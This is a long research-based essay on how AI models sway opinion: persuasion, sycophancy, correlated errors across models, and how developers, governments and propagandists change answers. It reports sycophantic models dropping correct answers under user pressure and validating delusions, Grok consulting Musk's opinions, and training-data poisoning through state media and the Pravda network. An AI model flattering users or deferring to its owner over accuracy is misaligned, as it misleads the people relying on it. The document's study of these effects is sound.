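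The researchers then limited the model to human speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models had been winning because of how much they wrote. A two-sentence summary above a page of search results has no room for that much text, so these results can't be assumed to apply to every way people encounter a model's output.

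### Models that agree with the user

Unlike a persuader, a sycophantic model leaves a person's opinion unchanged or strengthens it. It may agree with whatever view the user has stated, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, praise work because the user says they wrote it, or accept the user's account of a quarrel without question.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured these behaviours and then had people talk to the same systems. They set up four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. They tested each version on questions with two possible answers after a user had stated a view. A model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time, but the version with no special instructions matched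 it 72 to 80 per cent of the time.

The differences were larger on factual questions when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with 82 per cent of its answers correct, the uninstructed version with 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version with 9 per cent. On a hard test of general knowledge without any pressure, all four versions scored 53 or 54 per cent. The instructions hardly affected what the model could answer, but they did affect whether it kept a correct answer when the user argued against it.

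Two hundred people then used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They liked the accuracy-first version least. On a five-point scale they gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and they also trusted it less than the uninstructed one. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people objected to the disagreement or to its tone, because their instructions changed both. They also didn't measure accuracy in the conversations that people rated, so the result doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer. The explicitly sycophantic versions were no more popular than the uninstructed one, so developers have less reason to make their models more flattering than they already are.

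Sycophancy had little effect on opinions in these short discussions. People changed their rating in about 37 per cent of discussions, whichever version they spoke to. Their confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and only 4 per cent with the uninstructed one, though this difference was less certain after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. With about fifty people for each version, the study could easily have missed modest effects. It also had no group that thought about the questions without an AI, so it can't show whether agreement made anyone more confident than they would have become alone.

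Other experiments have found clearer harm. Naveed and Fain report that Cheng and colleagues found sycophantic answers about personal conflicts made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic political conversations left people with more extreme and more certain views. Bo and colleagues found that sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. A model can do this last kind of harm without introducing a false belief, by leaving in place one that a better adviser would have corrected.

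The largest source of evidence from ordinary use is an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They found severe potential for reality distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though it was the most common of the severe problems they looked for. It clustered in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health and was much rarer in technical work. In some cases, the model endorsed a user's elaborate story of persecution, or a belief in their own spiritual importance, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". If such exchanges occurred in one of every 2,000 conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 50,000 of them daily.

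Among users who clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Few users click either button, and those who do may be unusual. In the same feedback data, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who was clicking could also explain the increase.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. A few conversations did contain evidence of real harm, including users who adopted conspiracy theories that the model had validated and then acted on them. The method is likely to miss subtler cases. A summary with the kind of slight lean that GPT-4o gave to its summary of the Seattle strike looks like a normal, helpful answer, and nobody reading the transcript would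 flag it. The figure of one in a thousand therefore covers dramatic cases, and subtle ones could be more common.

### When both happen at once

Slant moves different users towards the same view, while sycophancy reinforces the view each user already holds. An example with invented numbers shows why these effects need not cancel out.

Suppose two neighbours rate their support for clearing the forest at 30 and 70 out of 100, and both consult a model whose answers lean towards 60. If each moves a fifth of the way towards 60, they end at 36 and 68, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32. If the model has no lean but its answers flatter both neighbours, moving each 5 points further in the direction they already favoured, they end at 25 and 75, with a gap of 50. If both effects occur together, they end at 31 and 73. The gap is then 42, so a pollster who tracked only polarisation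 would see little change, even though average support has risen from 50 to 52 and both neighbours hold their views partly because of the model.

Whether a model's own slant or its tendency to agree with users has more effect probably depends on how people ask. A user who reveals no opinion gives the model nothing to agree with, so the answer reflects whatever slant the model has. A user who opens with "I think we should approve this, don't you?" invites agreement. If ten officers in an organisation receive the same slanted briefing, they will share a mistake, whereas a sycophantic model will support each of them in their own. A meeting could expose the sycophancy if the officers started with different views, but it is much less likely to expose the shared mistake.

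### What people think other people think

People also form beliefs about one another's opinions, often from what others write. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied how models affect these beliefs. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults each wrote opinion paragraphs on three political questions. A model then wrote its own version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their view. Readers judged both versions without knowing which was which. There were 11,091 readers across the whole project.

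AI help made writers seem 4 to 5 points more extreme in their politics on a 100-point scale, and about 8 points more confident. It also made them seem better educated, more hopeful and less angry. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek had similar effects. Supplying a full paragraph instead of only a rating reduced the distortion by roughly half.

The writers left most of this uncorrected. They edited the model's version only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases. Most said they didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme, yet a pop-up warning that this tends to happen changed neither how often they edited nor which version they chose. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance also failed. Using a second model to select among several drafts reduced the unwanted distortions, but writers were then less willing to accept the result.

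Readers' ratings also varied less from one AI-assisted writer to the next on 22 of the 29 qualities they judged, partly because the model changed weak or hesitant paragraphs the most. A councillor reading a hundred letters about the forest might conclude that residents are surer of themselves and more strongly opposed than they are, and might miss how many were torn. In further tests with 8,798 readers, people trusted AI-assisted writers more and found the AI's text more persuasive when it distorted more.

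The readers' impressions did not necessarily become less accurate. Röttger and colleagues compared the AI-assisted text with the paragraph the writer had composed alone, which can also misrepresent the writer. When writers preferred the AI version, they said just over half the time that it reflected their opinion better. Some may have held strong views that they expressed timidly. But that would hardly explain why the model also made writers seem richer and more likely to be native English speakers, so at least part of the change must have made readers' impressions less accurate.

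### From paid experiments to ordinary use

Almost everyone in these experiments was paid to take part, and many joined through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Few people would otherwise choose to spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues think this reluctance may be the most important limit on AI persuasion. But they also note that their participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, even though they could have left after two with full pay.

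This objection weakens the case about persuasion far more than the case about slant, because people don't have to seek out a debate to read a summary above their search results, and 60 per cent of American adults say they read such summaries. The average shift in opinion across a population is roughly the share of people exposed multiplied by the average shift among them. If 1 per cent of adults had a conversation that moved them 12 points, average opinion would move by 0.12 points. If 60 per cent read summaries that moved them 2.5 points, it would move by 1.5 points, more than ten times as much. The second calculation assumes that all the summaries lean the same way on the same issue and that the uncertain result from the history experiment is real, so it illustrates why reach matters but isn't an estimate of the actual effect.

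Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, though in the 2023 writing experiment only about 14 per cent guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. In the 2026 experiments, people could also give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, talking to a model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The sum was small and participants had only just received it, but giving money away takes more commitment than answering a survey question.

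The participants were also mostly members of the public answering as private individuals. The results hold up well within that population, since the models' advantage over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, though it was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. None of the experiments described here tested planning officers or judges on cases they were deciding, where they have training, colleagues and a reason to get it right. Separate experiments test whether such people accept wrong factual answers.

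Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 people from their later experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The increase in donations had also disappeared when the researchers gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months later.

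The remaining 1.9 points is small but somewhat surprising. If an effect lost 60 per cent of its strength every month, only about a ten-thousandth would remain after ten months, but about a seventh did. The two figures come from different models and different people, so they aren't points on a single curve, but they suggest that opinions fall back quickly at first and then settle a little away from where they began. For someone who consults a model every day, these small shifts might add up, or they might cancel out because the next answer leans the other way. An experiment with only one conversation can't show which happens.

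## Why would many users receive the same mistakes?

Comparing answers or taking a vote won't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Researchers call it monoculture when many decision-makers depend on the same model or on models that behave alike. The term comes from farming, where planting a single variety may increase the harvest in most years but can let one disease destroy the whole crop.

### Where shared mistakes come from

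The most obvious reason is that many people use the same model. Two users who ask it the same question rarely get identical text, but the substance tends to be the same. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times per model. A model usually gave much the same answer each time, even with settings that allow a lot of randomness.

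Buying a different product doesn't guarantee a different model. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that only a handful of companies have the resources to develop a large model. Many other products run on what those companies have built. In an extreme case reported by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the exam questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. An office that bought both to check one against the other would have learned almost nothing.

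Different companies train their models on much of the same text. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) explains that this text overrepresents dominant languages and cultures, and that next-word prediction favours whatever usually comes next. If a misconception appears in the text more often than its correction, several companies' models may well learn to repeat it.

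In a question that went viral, a user who wants their car washed and lives 100 metres from the car wash asks whether to walk or drive. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Convergence Problem* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all recommended walking. The columnist attributes this to text about short distances, which usually recommends walking. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would explain why three companies' products made the same mistake.

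Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that tuning models on human ratings makes their writing even less varied. If raters at different companies like the same kind of answer, their ratings will push the models toward it. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, so one model's mistake can turn up in another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this, or overlapping sources of data, might explain why DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o give such similar answers. They can't tell which, because companies keep the details of their training secret.

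### What shared mistakes do to a group's judgment

Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, such as whether a site flooded in the last century. Each is right 65 per cent of the time, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.65ᵏ × 0.35¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. The answer is about 99.9 per cent, so a large group of mediocre judges is almost never wrong. Now let all 101 follow a model that is right 90 per cent of the time. Every one of them does better than before, but, as with the five officers who copied a model, the majority is now only as good as the model. The group's failure rate rises from about one in 1,000 to one in ten.

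The group's majority vote becomes less accurate well before everyone copies the model. If 20 of the 101 people copy it and the rest judge for themselves, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. If 40 copy it, the majority is right only about 90 per cent of the time, because when the model is wrong, the other 61 people almost never cast the 51 correct votes needed to outvote it.

This loss occurs only where people pool their judgments. If 101 councils each decide about a site of their own and are right 65 per cent of the time, they make about 35 wrong decisions in total. If they follow a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, they make about ten. If the same question arises at every site, councils that follow the model still make about ten errors on average, but there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them is wrong and a 10 per cent chance that all 101 are.

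Estimates of a quantity, such as the cost of a flood, follow a similar rule. Let σ² be the variance of each person's estimate, a measure of how widely the errors spread. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. The average of n estimates then has a variance of

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ].

The first term inside the final brackets shrinks as more people join, but the second doesn't. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.3007σ², about what 3.3 independent estimates would give. Increasing the group to a million people would barely reduce the variance.

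Shared errors do less harm in small groups. Suppose people working alone typically miss the flood's cost by £10 million, while people who use a model typically miss by only £4 million, but their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The average of three model users is typically off by £2.9 million, compared with £5.8 million for three people working alone. With 1,000 people, the average is typically off by about £2.2 million for model users and £0.3 million for people working alone. People working alone do better once the group reaches about 19. A good shared model could therefore improve the typical committee's decisions while weakening markets, elections and professions, which draw on many separate judgments.

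Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes a simulation of investment advice in which Andrew Lo of MIT and colleagues had seven models value a share under 64 sets of conditions. The more capable a model was, the less its valuation changed with the conditions. Adding shares to a portfolio based on such valuations reduced its risk only to a certain level, much as adding people does in the formula.

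### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared tool can do harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces and never fails unexpectedly. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that its rival can also use. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranked highest.

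In a simplified version with invented numbers, one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to rank them second or third. The algorithm ranks them first 70 per cent of the time. If both firms use their own evaluators, one of them hires the excellent candidate 88 per cent of the time, because the second firm's evaluator often spots the excellent candidate when the first firm's has missed them. If both firms use the more accurate algorithm, the chance falls to 85 per cent. When the algorithm ranks the wrong person first, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, who is the excellent one only half the time.

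Neither firm can fix this by itself. When both use human evaluators, each has a 44 per cent chance of hiring the excellent candidate. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to about 50 per cent, so both are tempted to switch. Once both have switched, each has a 42.5 per cent chance, and a firm that went back to its human evaluator would lower its chance to 40.5 per cent.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under fairly general conditions on how rankings go wrong, this trap occurs at some level of accuracy, but they didn't show that it occurs at every level. In the example, an algorithm that ranked the excellent candidate first more than 76 per cent of the time would do better than the independent evaluators even when both firms used it. The result assumes that both firms value the same qualities and that their evaluators' mistakes are independent. The second assumption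 is doubtful if the evaluators went to the same schools and read the same advice on hiring.

Other theoretical results are less worrying. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest loss of welfare that can arise in a hiring market with advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there, though it leaves the question open for other models. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people, but those who get offers have more choice about where to work.

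### How often models choose the same wrong answer

The harm from monoculture depends on how strongly models' errors correlate. Kim and colleagues measured this using two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Across the 71 models in one collection, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice among three wrong options. Across the 349 models in the other, where most questions had more options, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

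Models matched more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities.

Some of this agreement would probably occur among people too, because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong options. If the official answer to a question is wrong, models that answer correctly will all appear to make the same mistake. Questions with wrong official answers make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors, which could explain some of the link between accuracy and agreement. Giving the same questions to people would help separate these explanations.

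Models agree on the same wrong answer more on some questions than on others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23 per cent of them. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between that level, where the models' answers were scattered, and 100 per cent, where they all gave the same wrong answer.

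*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models made independent errors, their majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time even if each was right only 70 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a lawyer who didn't already know the law couldn't tell which model was right.

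Exam questions differ from office work, so Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. By the variance formula, the average of all 20 models would then be about as informative as 1.5 independent ratings. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because any quirk in a human rating counts as an error by every model, which raises the measured correlation.

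They then simulated 20 firms with the same vacancy. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of applicants got no interview at any firm. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would have got none. This gap doesn't measure error, because firms that all ranked the applicants perfectly would turn away the same three-quarters.

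### Questions without a right answer

For open-ended requests, researchers measure how similar the responses are. A program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same requests. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

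Much of a 0.8 similarity score comes from both answers responding to the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to one request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. This doesn't explain all of the similarity, since about 61 per cent of the same-request pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported scored above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas.

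People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that do the same may be reflecting human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but discarded them because they suspected that most of the people they paid had used a language model. Kim and colleagues cite one study that did compare models with people, by Wenger and Kenett, in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

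In a study summarised in the *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, business dilemmas with two options, such as whether to use technology to automate jobs or to augment them. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the models usually clustered on the same option across 15,000 simulations. In many cases the preference persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. They think the models absorbed the connotations of business vocabulary, in which "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated.

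The study didn't examine what firms did with the advice. It also can't show that the popular option was wrong, since augmenting jobs may usually be the better choice. But the researchers expected the advice to vary with the details of each situation, and worryingly, it mostly didn't. Even good advice can lose its value when competitors all receive it, because a firm trying to stand out gains little if its rivals make the same move.

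A shared bias can lead to different recommendations. Seth Wynes of the University of Waterloo and his collaborators sent several models 54,888 prompts, some about policies that trade lower emissions against other goals, such as protecting wildlife. On average, the models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the existing policy than changing it, whichever policy that was, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026). Two councils with opposite policies could therefore both receive advice to keep them. Anyone who compared the advice would see what looked like healthy disagreement and could easily miss the shared bias.

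### One meaning for every user

Some questions contain a word that people reasonably understand in different ways. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one meaning of such a word and bypasses the discussion through which people would normally choose one. In 2023, for example, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depict "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible contains passages that arguably qualify, but a yes or no from the model doesn't show that such a case is borderline.

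Hiring managers face the same problem when they ask a model which applicant is most "qualified". One manager might care most about productivity, another about teamwork and a third about leadership. If the model picks an applicant using its own mix of criteria, all three may believe the assessment is objective. They would be mistaken even if the model had every fact about the applicants right, because its answer also depended on those criteria. Every manager who uses that model can make the same mistake.

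People and institutions also settle ambiguous terms. A court that defines a word usually gives signed reasons and allows an appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model's answer usually comes without these safeguards, that users tend to take it as final, and that the same system applies its reading to an enormous number of cases. Their conceptual paper collects examples from many fields but doesn't measure how often users would have chosen a different meaning.

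Different models don't always use a word with the same meaning either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite studies that found different definitions of "hate speech" in different models. They also describe an experiment by He and colleagues in which a panel of models applied written principles to various scenarios. The models disagreed in 85 per cent of cases on a principle about what benefits humanity. A single meaning is therefore most likely to spread among users of one popular service. Users of different services may instead misunderstand each other because they use the same word for different things.

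### How much variety remains

Models sometimes agree because they are correct, and similarity scores can't distinguish this from shared error. The exam results isolate shared error by counting only wrong answers, and they still show far more agreement than chance would produce.

Users also word their questions differently, which reduces the overlap in answers somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics and tried several more demanding instructions, such as telling the model to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase. Users also have to suspect that an answer is the standard one before thinking to ask for another.

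Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, provide the broadest measurement of variety in factual content. They asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different ways, split the answers into 70 million individual claims and grouped together claims with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group i, their measure of diversity is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

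A model that makes four points equally often scores 4. If one of those points accounts for 85 per cent of its claims and the others for 5 per cent each, the model scores 1.8.

Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3, though Alibaba's Qwen family was an exception. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Giving models retrieved web pages increased variety, raising a typical model's score from about 940 to about 1,600. All the models still scored below ordinary web search. The top 40 Google results for a topic scored 3,110 on average, at least 18.7 per cent more than GPT-5's 2,621.

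Few people read 40 web pages on a topic, so this comparison shows how much variety each source makes available, not how much one person takes in. The measure also counts false claims along with true ones. A model that dropped a popular myth would score lower and inform its users better. (Diversity in what users themselves write is a separate matter, which depends on how models and people influence each other over time.)

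The finding that newer models are more varied is compatible with the finding that more accurate models share more of their errors, because the two studies measured different things. A newer model can cover more points about the Berlin Wall than an older one and still give the same wrong exam answer as other models. Shared errors can also become rarer even as models agree more often when they are wrong. Suppose two older models are both wrong on 20 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two newer ones are both wrong on 5 per cent and give the same wrong answer on four-fifths of those. Shared errors have fallen from 10 per cent of questions to 4 per cent. But when both newer models are wrong, someone who compares their answers will notice a discrepancy only one time in five, compared with one time in two for the older pair.

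Metaphors about time also suggest that newer models give slightly more varied answers. The river appeared in 90.2 per cent of the answers from the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, and in 80.5 per cent of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from more recent ones. The two sets contained different kinds of models and the request was worded slightly differently, which may explain part of the drop.

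Variety has increased overall, but gaps remain. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about events and public figures in eight countries with the relevant Wikipedia articles. For five of the countries, the claims reflected the English article significantly more than the local-language one, and the reverse was not clearly true for any country. Web retrieval also helped some countries' topics much more than others, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the United States. People who ask about Brazilian history in English may now receive a wider range of claims than a few years ago, but all still miss what only Portuguese sources mention.

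## Who can change the answers that many people receive?

When many people get much the same answer from a model, anyone who can change that answer can change what all of them read. Most slants and errors are accidents of how developers build models, but some changes are deliberate. Those who can make them include developers, governments, propagandists and advertisers.

### Where someone can change an answer

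Developers choose a model's training data, but they take much of it from the open web, so anyone who publishes large amounts of freely available text has some influence over it. That influence is slow, because it appears only when a new model comes out, and very hard to see, because companies rarely publish what they trained on. Developers control tuning directly. Users may notice a sudden change in a model's tone, but they can't inspect the ratings or written rules that caused it unless the company releases them.

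A system prompt is much quicker to change. The developer, or a business that builds a product on the developer's model, can rewrite it in minutes and affect every conversation that starts afterwards. Users normally can't see it, though some companies publish theirs.

Three parties control how retrieved web pages affect answers. The site's owner writes the page, a search engine ranks it, and the developer decides how far the model should trust it. This route is the most visible because many products link to their sources, but a link doesn't show who paid for the page. With paid placement, an advertiser buys space from the developer. Readers can see a labelled advert beneath an answer, but they can't see a payment that changes which product the answer recommends.

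Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, points out in Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026) that companies don't disclose exactly how they train their commercial models or decide which sources to use. Outsiders therefore mostly have to infer a change from the models' answers.

### Developers

The clearest cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because it publicly answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had made an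 unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, review changes before they were made, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for about 16 hours. It said the update had added old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and that these led Grok to echo extremist users. The underlying model hadn't changed. The same month, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an xAI product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. If that is right, an owner's views can affect answers even when nobody has instructed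 the model to follow them.

These explanations come from the company, and outsiders can't fully check them. Whoever made the changes, a few lines of text altered Grok's replies to everyone within hours. People noticed the changes quickly because the results were bizarre and public. In private conversations, a prompt that made a chatbot mention a policy's drawbacks slightly more often than its benefits could go unnoticed for much longer.

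Google and OpenAI have had similar trouble. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention in *State media control influences large language models* that Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback from users. The update changed the model's tuning, and it reached ChatGPT's users as widely as a new prompt would have.

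Companies also change answers after outsiders test them, and can remove a mistake for all users. After journalists sent Microsoft some questions that Bing's AI summaries had handled badly, Bing stopped showing summaries for those questions, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Google said it had already updated some of its own answers.

A developer's choices affect answers even when the developer isn't trying to steer anyone. In October 2026, a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and search tools on questions about the American midterm elections, and found that accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. McQue reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated information about how to vote one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's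 safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used an interface meant for programmers. The researchers said their comparison with the ordinary website gave similar results.

### Governments

Governments can influence answers by setting conditions on the models they buy. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into contracts. Agencies must also obtain basic documentation from suppliers and a way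 for users to report answers that break the rules.

The order's stated aim is to give government reliable information, and its examples of the problem include AI images that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Conservatives also complain about what chatbots leave out. Fox News reported that three major chatbots, when asked for the latest major developments involving the Democratic candidate Graham Platner, largely ignored a controversy over his old Reddit posts. The president of the Media Research Center, a conservative group, called this the next phase of media bias. Facts alone can't settle this dispute, because it is about which developments count as major.

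Critics object that the order lets the customer decide what is neutral. The order also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a harmful ideology, so a developer could satisfy an agency with a model biased in the opposite direction. Defenders can reply that a government may choose what it buys, that the order applies only to federal contracts, and that it permits judgments a user can see. But a developer that retunes its main model to win a contract also changes the answers its other customers get, and it doesn't have to tell them why.

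China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical standard from 2024 adds that a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The stated aims include national security, the public interest and the healthy development of the technology, and the measures also prohibit discrimination and false information. The objection is that the measures make one party's political position a condition of doing business. Their influence also reaches abroad. Waight and colleagues recall that when the Chinese company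 DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, people around the world noticed how closely its answers matched the Chinese government's preferences.

A government can even affect models it neither buys nor regulates, by publishing text that ends up in their training data. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text used for training, for passages that closely matched articles scripted by the Chinese state or distributed on an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24 per cent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked those sites would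 still have taken in most of the matching text.

The researchers then gave Llama 2, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese, extra training on different kinds of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web text had weaker effects. The researchers also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 per cent, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries, where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government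 more favourably in the local language than in English. The researchers repeated several of these audits on newer models, with similar results.

This doesn't prove that state media caused the pattern in commercial models, because their training data is secret. A more favourable answer also isn't necessarily less accurate, since English-language text has its own slants. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintended, but they worry that governments will now publish text in order to influence models. Languages with little text online are probably the most exposed. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur.

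### The Pravda dispute

Some researchers think Russian propagandists are already doing this deliberately. The Pravda network, unrelated to the newspaper of that name, is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The articles may therefore be meant for language models rather than people. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project called this tactic "LLM grooming" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

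In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. Both work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who had told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Four days after the report appeared, NewsGuard (2025) launched a service to protect AI companies from such operations. It therefore had a commercial interest in the finding, which is a reason to look for independent tests.

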